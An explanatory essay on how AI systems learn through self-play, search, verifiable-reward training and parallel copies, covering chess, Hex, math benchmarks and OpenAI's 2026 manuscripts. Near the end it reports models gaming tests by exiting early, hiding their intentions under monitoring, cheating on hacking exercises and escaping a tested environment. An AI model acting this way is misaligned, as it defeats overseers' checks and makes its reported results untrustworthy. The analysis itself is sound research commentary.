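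AlphaZero got only the rules from outside its simulator, so one could say that it learned chess from no examples. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the question of how to count simulated play in a discussion of EfficientZero. That program needs only two hours of real play on each Atari game, partly because it also practises on a learned model of the game. Byrnes compared this to someone who learns the rules of chess in 15 minutes and then sits in a chair for 8,000 years, playing against himself in his head.

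He thinks AlphaZero's 40 million games are an important clue to how the system works. Even if a later version needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900 itself, he would still want to know about those games, because they suggest that the system gets its skill differently from a person who becomes strong after a few thousand games.

The usual reply is that the goal is to win. Machines can rehearse millions of games and people cannot, which puts people at a disadvantage but doesn't make the machine's victory less real. The comparison with one grandmaster may also be misleading, because people may rehearse more than they are aware of, for instance while asleep, and a grandmaster inherits centuries of opening theory from other players. AlphaZero started without that theory and rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings, each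 of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games.

The reply is right about the danger from any skill a machine can practise this way, because an opponent faces the finished system, not its training history. But the number of games still helps to predict where the method will fail. A lost game of chess uses a few seconds of AlphaZero's computing time. If every attempt required a laboratory experiment or a real negotiation, nobody could pay for 44 million of them.

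### When simulated experience can replace real experience

Brockman claimed that if you can run a simulation of a problem at a large enough scale, "there's no barrier to what you can do," according to PCGamesInsider.biz. Berner and colleagues more cautiously suggest that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams with opposed interests, if developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel. They tested the methods on only one game, so this is still a hypothesis. The successes above depended on four conditions, which real tasks meet to very different degrees.

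The hardest requirement of self-play to meet is a fast and accurate simulator. In chess, a simulated game is a real game. Software is similar because a copy of a program behaves much like the original, and so is formal mathematics because a computer can apply the rules exactly. Physical tasks are harder to simulate. Chelsea Finn, then a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that simulations teach a robot arm basic physics but miss the details of touching surfaces, so screwing on a bottle cap or performing surgery also takes real practice. Still, an imperfect simulator is sometimes enough. OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn a block in its fingers, and the skill worked on the physical hand. No simulator of comparable quality exists for the reactions of voters or enemy commanders, and a learner that practises on a poor one will pick up tricks that work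 only because the simulator is wrong.

Protein folding looked like a promising case for self-play in 2018, because chemists roughly knew the rules and could score a proposed shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted protein shapes very well, but it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured. A task that resembles a game may still be easier to learn from real data.

Games also have an unambiguous score, as do some harmful tasks, such as reading a protected file or shooting down an aircraft in a simulator. Driving has no such score, because a car must arrive promptly while obeying the law and weighing risks to people's lives. A clear score can also reward the wrong behavior. Microsoft built its 2016 chatbot Tay to engage people, but Tay did this with racist insults, and the company took it offline within a day. A flawed score is less of a problem for someone who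 wants to cause harm than for developers who want a system to behave well, because a crude measure of damage may be good enough.

AlphaZero began by playing at random, and it could lose millions of games without consequences because it could always start a new one. An engineer can likewise reset a virtual computer in seconds. But experiments with pathogens take days or weeks, use up materials and can infect the experimenter, and a general cannot restart a war.

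Finally, the opponent in self-play is a copy of the learner, so it improves as the learner does and is always about equally good. A learner gains little from playing a much stronger opponent, because every attempt fails, or a much weaker one, because almost anything works. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Quanta Magazine that whenever the learner discovers something, its opponent immediately uses it too. Poker, air combat, and attack and defence in computer networks all have such opponents. Theorem proving has no opponent, so developers need another source of problems of the right difficulty.

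An equally matched copy also differs from a human opponent. Two copies that practise persuasion on each other may learn what persuades the copies rather than people. Self-play also failed to expose the weaknesses that later made the Go programs lose to odd strategies. AlphaStar needed human games partly to prepare it for strategies that people would use. This difference matters less for breaking into computers, because much of that work targets software that an attacker can copy and attack repeatedly.

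## Search by brute force and search by selection

Self-play improves a program's judgement in advance. A program can also make up for weak judgement when choosing, by examining many possible continuations or answers before it picks one, which AI researchers call search. Someone who can't tell which of a thousand keys fits a lock can still open it by trying them all, provided the lock allows repeated tries and it is obvious when a key turns.

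### Shannon's two types of chess program

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates how much computation perfect play by search would take. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, a game can go roughly 10¹²⁰ ways. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its opening move. A chess program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Shannon suggested a crude score, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, plus small corrections for features such as weak pawns.

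The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 for White, White should play the move that leads to +1.

Shannon's type A program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations. At one microsecond per evaluation, that is more than 16 minutes per move. The program would still play badly, because it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and count White as a queen ahead.

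A type B program follows checks, captures and threats until the position is quiet, and ignores moves that look pointless. If it could narrow 30 legal moves down to five at each turn, looking three moves ahead for each side would take 5⁶, or about 16,000 positions, instead of 30⁶, or 729 million. With 244 million positions, it could look six moves ahead. But the best move may be among the 25 it ignored. Shannon warned that moves which seem to give away a piece are often very strong, so a selective program needs fairly good judgement to begin with.

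He thought computers should calculate much more than human players do instead of copying them, because computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns. He added, however, that "a little selection goes a long way".

### How many positions people and machines examine

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was closer to type A. It used 480 purpose-built chess chips to examine more than a hundred million positions a second. Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent in the 2017 match, was also very fast, but it used many hand-written rules to skip unpromising moves. AlphaZero used its neural network to choose which moves to examine.

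| Player | Positions a second | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million on average in long searches, often quoted as 200 million | 7.6 billion in a minute, at the lower figure |
| Stockfish, in AlphaZero's tests | 70 million | 4.2 billion in a minute |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 | 4.8 million in a minute |
| Human grandmaster, rough estimate | 2 | 120 in a minute |
| Chess master in an experiment of the 1940s | – | 44 in the whole analysis |

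The last row comes from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. The master considered 16 lines of play. De Groot found that top players searched about as widely and deeply as amateurs, which suggested that they had an advantage because they were better at recognising good moves.

Later studies complicate this. Campitelli and Gobet used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and through more positions, sometimes ten times as many as in earlier studies. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. The results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

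Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's selective search as arguably more human-like, in the spirit of Shannon's proposal. This is a fair description when AlphaZero is compared with Stockfish, which examined 875 times as many positions. But even if a master considers 440 positions, ten times de Groot's figure, AlphaZero examines about 11,000 times as many in a minute. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Better judgement can apparently make search more productive as well as partly replace it.

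### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search could substitute for a given amount of training. The experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had them play each other at many stages of training. On the largest board, Jones also varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

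A program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position. Within that range, a developer with a hundredth of a rival's training computation could match the rival's playing strength by using about 225 times as much computation per move. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, but suggests that one can substitute for the other because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

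Training happens once, whereas search uses more compute on every move. Suppose training takes a million units of compute and each move takes one. Training ten times as much takes nine million more units and saves 14/15 of a unit per move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 million moves. A company with millions of customers would therefore do better to train more, while someone who needs a single good answer, such as one working cyberattack, would do better to search more. The exact rate at which training can replace search may be very different outside Hex, which has simple rules and a perfect simulator.

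*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network can play chess with almost no search. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each estimate. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. A network with 270 million weights then learned to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the highest. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the network looks at fewer positions than de Groot's master did.

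The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data, so it did not simply remember the answers. But its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

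The network also had a rating of 2299 in the researchers' own tournament. AlphaZero's network for judging positions was rated 1992 by itself and 2470 with a search of 400 simulated lines per move. With that 478-point gap, the version with search should score about 94% against the version without. Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, was rated 2711.

Search therefore still helps a trained network a great deal. The new network also depended on search, which Stockfish had done in advance. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than its teacher. They also let Stockfish choose between the network's top moves when all of them looked almost certain to win, because the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

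### Long chains of reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model can search for a solution by writing out intermediate steps. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, produce long chains of these steps, in which they can try an approach, detect a mistake and go back.

Longer chains of reasoning are more likely to contain a mistake. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, a 100-step chain is free of mistakes only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the model corrects nine out of ten mistakes, each step is in effect 99.9% reliable and the whole chain is right 90% of the time. A model with mediocre first guesses can therefore sustain long reasoning if it is good at finding and fixing its errors.

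The other method, repeated sampling, is to start the whole task again many times and keep an attempt that works. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, 5,000 attempts give only a 0.5% chance of any success. The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, so halving the cost of an attempt lowers that average as much as doubling the chance of success.

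Jones noticed something similar in Hex, where a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. If one player draws 2n numbers and the other draws n, the first player has the highest of the 3n numbers two times in three. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

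Repeated sampling is useful only if someone can recognise the right answers. If a model is right once in a thousand attempts, picking one of 5,000 answers at random still gives only a 0.1% chance of being right, and taking the most common answer is unlikely to help. An automatic check can find the right answers, but only if it is strict. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones pass, so 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts do not improve that proportion, and a model may also learn to exploit flaws in the check.

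The formula also assumes that the attempts are not all wrong in the same way. Attempts by one model come from the same weights, so they are likely to share blind spots. Suppose 0.1% of a model's attempts succeed, averaged over a large set of problems. If every problem has a 0.1% chance of being solved per attempt, 1,000 attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. But if 1% of the problems have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is the same and 1,000 attempts will solve only 1%.

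### What expensive search bought in mathematics

Announced successes are weak evidence about p if nobody knows how many attempts failed. The mathematician Terence Tao made this criticism of AI results in mathematics during a 2026 lecture. Adamczewski and Bloom responded in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a test in which the problems, the budget and the failures are all public. Tom Adamczewski works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

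Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so a success is about as easy to recognise as it can be in research.

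A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none. At $300 an attempt, Astra's success rate implies a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further attempts by Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Astra solved five problems in total across all its attempts.

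| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved. The results look more like the uneven case above than the even one, since Astra solved two problems every time and never solved most of the others. If attempts are independent, 172 failures in a row suggest that the average chance of success on those 56 problems was below about 1.7% per attempt. It could be 1% or practically zero. At $500 an attempt, a solution would cost an average of $50,000 if the chance were 1% and $5 million if it were 0.01%.

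Successful attempts at the same problem sometimes used different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three, while both disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

The test may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. An earlier OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of code to translate into Lean. The failures in the main run are less likely to be due to too small a budget. Epoch had first measured Astra's spending at an older model's prices, so the failed attempts actually used $545 to $572 each. Epoch excluded a disproof of problem 1 from that run because it had cost $405.

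Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. At least twelve of the 17 were problems that Astra had not solved in the attempts above. The count does not show how much of this came from better models and how much from more search, but a few expensive failures were clearly poor evidence that a problem was out of reach.

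A low success rate also matters less to a searcher who doesn't need a particular problem solved. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures on the list, so its chance on one picked at random was about 3%, but someone who would have accepted a solution to any of them would have succeeded. An attacker with many acceptable targets has the same advantage.

### When nobody can list the options or score the outcome

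A common objection is that brute force works in chess because there are few options and the rules determine what each move does, whereas real life has far more options and no such rules. Steven Byrnes made a version of this argument in the discussion of EfficientZero. He regards planning one time step at a time as brute force and doubts that it can lead to common sense in the real world. A person can decide to go to the shop and buy cucumbers without considering the millions of muscle movements involved. If the trip took a million movements with ten options each, the number of possible plans would be about a million digits long. Five larger decisions with ten options each would give only 100,000 plans.

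Language models already avoid part of this problem because they plan in words and can treat "go to the shop" as a single step. Nobody can list all possible proofs of a conjecture either, but Astra still found two disproofs of problem 1. They took 27 and 84 hours of work, during which Astra could run programs, consult a library of papers, keep notes and delegate tasks to other AI agents. A search can evidently succeed without a complete list of options if the model proposes enough good ones.

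Search, like self-play, is difficult without a way to score the outcome. After OpenAI announced that Astra had made progress on ten other problems, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that mathematics gives right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice, while cancer research, military strategy and most real-world decisions do not, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

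Search is much less effective when the searcher judges plans poorly. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the searcher's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The plan that looks best out of 10,000 will on average be only 1.2 better than a typical plan, and only about 0.2 better than the plan that looks best out of 1,000. A searcher with perfect estimates would gain 1.5 from just ten plans. Systematic errors are worse, because a larger search is more likely to find a plan that these errors make look better than it is.

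Like self-play, brute force therefore works best for tasks with a quick and reliable test of success. When Shannon listed possible uses of such machines in 1950, he included strategic decisions, but only in "simplified military operations".

This limit offers less protection than it seems to, because a large project without a clear score can contain many parts that have one. A military planner cannot test a whole war in advance, but can use search to plan supply routes or break into an enemy's computers. Choosing which parts to work on still takes judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar point about research, noting that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the crucial intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

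## Machine-made problems with automatic checking

Finding a proof by search does not make a model better at the next problem. Developers can change this by training the model on its own successes. A program supplies a problem, the model attempts it several times, a verifier marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. As the model improves, harder problems replace those it always solves. AI researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody has to write solutions, and if a machine also makes the problems, the amount of practice depends mainly on computing power.

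### One update with eight attempts

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts one problem several times, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

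Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The method also limits how much the model can change in one update and penalises differences from an earlier version of the model.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, while six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

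The effect is easiest to see in a model with only two methods, one that always works and one that never does. At first the model picks the working method 25% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are the logarithm of the chance of making it divided by the chance of not making it. The update raises the log-odds by the step size times 0.43, which is (2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25)/8. With a step size of 0.5, the model then picks the working method 29% of the time. Real training uses much smaller steps and many more problems.

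If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that some pass and some fail is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
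| 99% | 7.7% |

Practice is therefore most productive on problems that the model solves some of the time.

### Four systems

AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program for olympiad geometry, avoided the need for early successes by making problems and solutions together. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program drew nearly a billion random diagrams and deduced everything it could about each. It then worked backwards from each conclusion to find the premises it needed. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs. About nine million of the proofs used a point or line that the theorem did not mention.

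A deduction program cannot add such a point on its own. A small language model, trained from scratch on the synthetic proofs, learned to suggest them. Whenever the deduction program got stuck, the model added something to the diagram and the deduction program tried again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. The best earlier program had solved 10, and the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9.

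DeepMind's AlphaProof covers other areas of mathematics and combines a trained network with an AlphaZero-style search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its design. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean, the proof-checking language, often translating the same problem in many different ways. AlphaProof may still be able to practise on a mistranslated problem by trying to prove or disprove it.

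For hard problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. It generates a huge number of variants of a problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and practises on them until it can solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. It needed days for problems that contestants had to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours.

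*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method also works without a formal language. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a model that had only learned to predict text. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning and scored only whether its final answer was right and in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers and go back over its steps. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used some curated examples to train the finished product, R1.

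People wrote R1-Zero's practice problems, but in *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a model write its own. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. Its reward for setting a task is 1 minus its average success rate at solving that task, so it gets 0.75 for a task it solves a quarter of the time. It gets nothing for tasks it always or never solves, which keeps the difficulty near the limit of its ability.

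Training began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. A model with seven billion weights raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it was trained only on programs. The average gain was 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion, so stronger starting models gained more.

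### What the method inherits from people

The main objection is that the starting model must sometimes succeed, and can do so only because people have already supplied a great deal of expert material. All four systems had some human help, but the amount varied widely.

| System | Supplied by people | Made by machines | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Rules of deduction and types of construction | 100 million theorems with proofs | Deduction program |
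| AlphaProof | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, 300,000 proof steps, a million problems | 80 million formal statements | Lean |
| R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text, practice problems | 5.3 million attempts | Known answers and program tests |
| Absolute Zero | A starting model trained on trillions of tokens | All the practice tasks | Running the program |

"Zero" in the last two names describes only the reinforcement learning stage, which came after training on text. AlphaGeometry is the best counter-example to the objection, since its language model was trained on no human proofs. But it worked in a narrow field whose rules people had already written down completely.

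In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that laboratories buy so many expert demonstrations because training requires some initial success. His examples include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers who write realistic reviews of company takeovers. Forethought similarly cites a reported OpenAI project that paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training.

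R1-Zero needed an average of about 26 attempts (rollouts) per problem, fewer than the hundreds to thousands that Patel describes. It went through its problems about 1.6 times and made 16 attempts at a problem on each pass. It still needed far more practice problems than any student does.

Demonstrations matter most at the start. Once a model succeeds in a few per cent of attempts, it can produce its own examples. Training on easier variants of a problem, as AlphaProof does, may also bring a model to that success rate. The objection is strongest in fields that have neither written material nor a way to grade easy exercises. Forethought considers generalisation from reinforcement learning still fairly limited. If so, developers would have to build separate practice tasks for many parts of a complex job.

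### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

Researchers also dispute whether this training teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

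Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and that the model's reasoning becomes somewhat less varied. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 80% is very useful, but the model could already solve that problem before the training.

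Other evidence supports this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's starting model already sometimes reconsidered its own answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that training a mathematics model with random scores raised its results on a standard test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct scores. Random scores contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from abilities the model already had. The effect was largely absent in other families of models, so it is risky to generalise from this one.

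Two replies defend the view that training can add abilities. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models often reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, especially when they get hundreds of guesses. When only attempts with sound reasoning counted, trained models stayed ahead of base models. An AI model judged the reasoning, so this result depends on that model's reliability.

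In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. It learned to solve some types of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. This is good evidence that such training can produce new abilities, though Yue and colleagues may still be right about shorter training on familiar kinds of problem.

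Sharpening a model's existing abilities can increase the danger as much as adding new ones. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 35% of the time, even though it could sometimes do each step before.

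### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

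About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 groups chosen because their problems were prominent, and recorded a Lean proof of the main result for 19. Five more had Lean proofs only of companion results. The table gives the status of some well-known problems on 11 October.

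| Claimed result | Lean proof |
|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems | Yes |
| A lower limit than before on the work needed to multiply large matrices (exponent at most 9/4) | Yes |
| How closely fractions can approximate π (irrationality exponent 2) | Yes |
| Mahler's conjectures about the volumes of convex shapes | Symmetric case only |
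| No general method can decide whether polynomial equations have solutions in fractions | No |
| The Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects (CM abelian varieties) | No |
| Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment in every direction, have full dimension in four-dimensional space | No |

Xie relied on AI readings of the manuscripts and did not run any of the Lean code. Aryal compiled 96 of the Lean projects to study how the proofs are built (*Studying proof data with proof theory*, 2026). Lean accepts valid proofs even if they are clumsy, and in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer, compared with 13% in Lean's main library.

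Problems soon appeared in the other manuscripts. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Retraction Watch reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding it, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

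Independent checking is slow because few people can read the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. He found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

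*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI refereeing tool that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints of AI-written mathematics. OpenAI's own review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro revised a flawed proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. Training that relied on those three reviews would have rewarded a false proof.

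### Where checking fails

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that one manuscript in OpenAI's collection is about two-dimensional objects, but its Lean version omits the requirement that they be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

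Such slips are common even when people write the statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people translated into Lean and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. A public collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections for mistakes of this type.

A Lean proof can also establish the right result without confirming the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that the paper and the Lean proof do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

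Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that even most mathematics written by AI models comes without a way to check it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about ten research problems in specialised fields, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Developers can ask another AI model to grade the answers, but the model being trained may then get better at getting high grades than at the task.

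Physical experiments may give a clear result but take too long. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts. If each had required a three-day laboratory experiment, with a thousand running at once, its training would have taken about 44 years. Practising first on written questions could reduce the number of experiments, but only as far as skill at answering them carries over to the laboratory.

A model may also pass the check without doing the task. In the worked update above, the two successful attempts would have been reinforced just as strongly if both had cheated. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to make programs exit before the tests could fail. When the developers penalised it for thinking openly about such tricks, it learned to hide its intentions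 and kept cheating.

Better models still cheat on automatic checks. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that, in a July 2026 evaluation on hacking exercises, most of its agents cheated to obtain the secret text that counted as proof of success. Such cheating makes a score poor evidence of the intended skill, but it does not show that the system is harmless. The agents also combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape an environment that OpenAI had tested and believed secure.

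*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* also points out that one working break-in proves a system is vulnerable, just as one correct proof settles that a theorem is true, but no number of failed break-ins can prove that a system is secure. Automatic checking can therefore give an AI learning to attack systems a definite success to learn from, while a defender usually learns only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

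## How parallel copies pool their experience

If one copy of a model discovers how to break into a system, training can give the skill to every other copy. People have to pass on what they learn through speech, writing and demonstration, and much of it gets lost. Copies of a neural network have identical weights, so developers can calculate a change to the weights from one copy's experience and apply it to all of them. A thousand copies can gather a thousand years of practice in a year, but they don't necessarily learn a thousand times as much as one copy would in that time.

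### One learner on many machines

Parallel copies usually pool their experience by averaging gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. After each copy acts, a program computes a gradient from what happened. It then averages the gradients from all copies and applies the same adjustment to every copy.

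Suppose four copies of a model, each learning from its own experience, compute changes of +3, −1, +2 and 0 thousandths to the same weight. All four copies then apply the average change, +1 thousandth, so they remain identical. A single machine that processed all four experiences together would have made the same change. The copies therefore gather experience faster than one learner could, but they learn no more from each piece of it.

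OpenAI Five, the program that beat the Dota 2 world champions, divided this work among four kinds of machine, as Berner and colleagues describe. Rollout machines ran the games. A second group chose the heroes' actions, and a third, with up to 1,536 graphics processors, computed the gradients. Each processor used 1,920 time steps of play, so the batch of experience behind one adjustment reached 2.9 million time steps. The fourth kind, a central store, held the latest weights, which the second group fetched about once a minute.

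The delay between acting and learning mattered a great deal. A game could take two hours to run, and at first the rollout machines sent their data only when a game had finished. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and gradients from the old games were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent a fragment after every 34 seconds of play. Even a lag of about eight published versions of the weights, or a few minutes in a project that lasted months, slowed training significantly.

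### How many copies are useful

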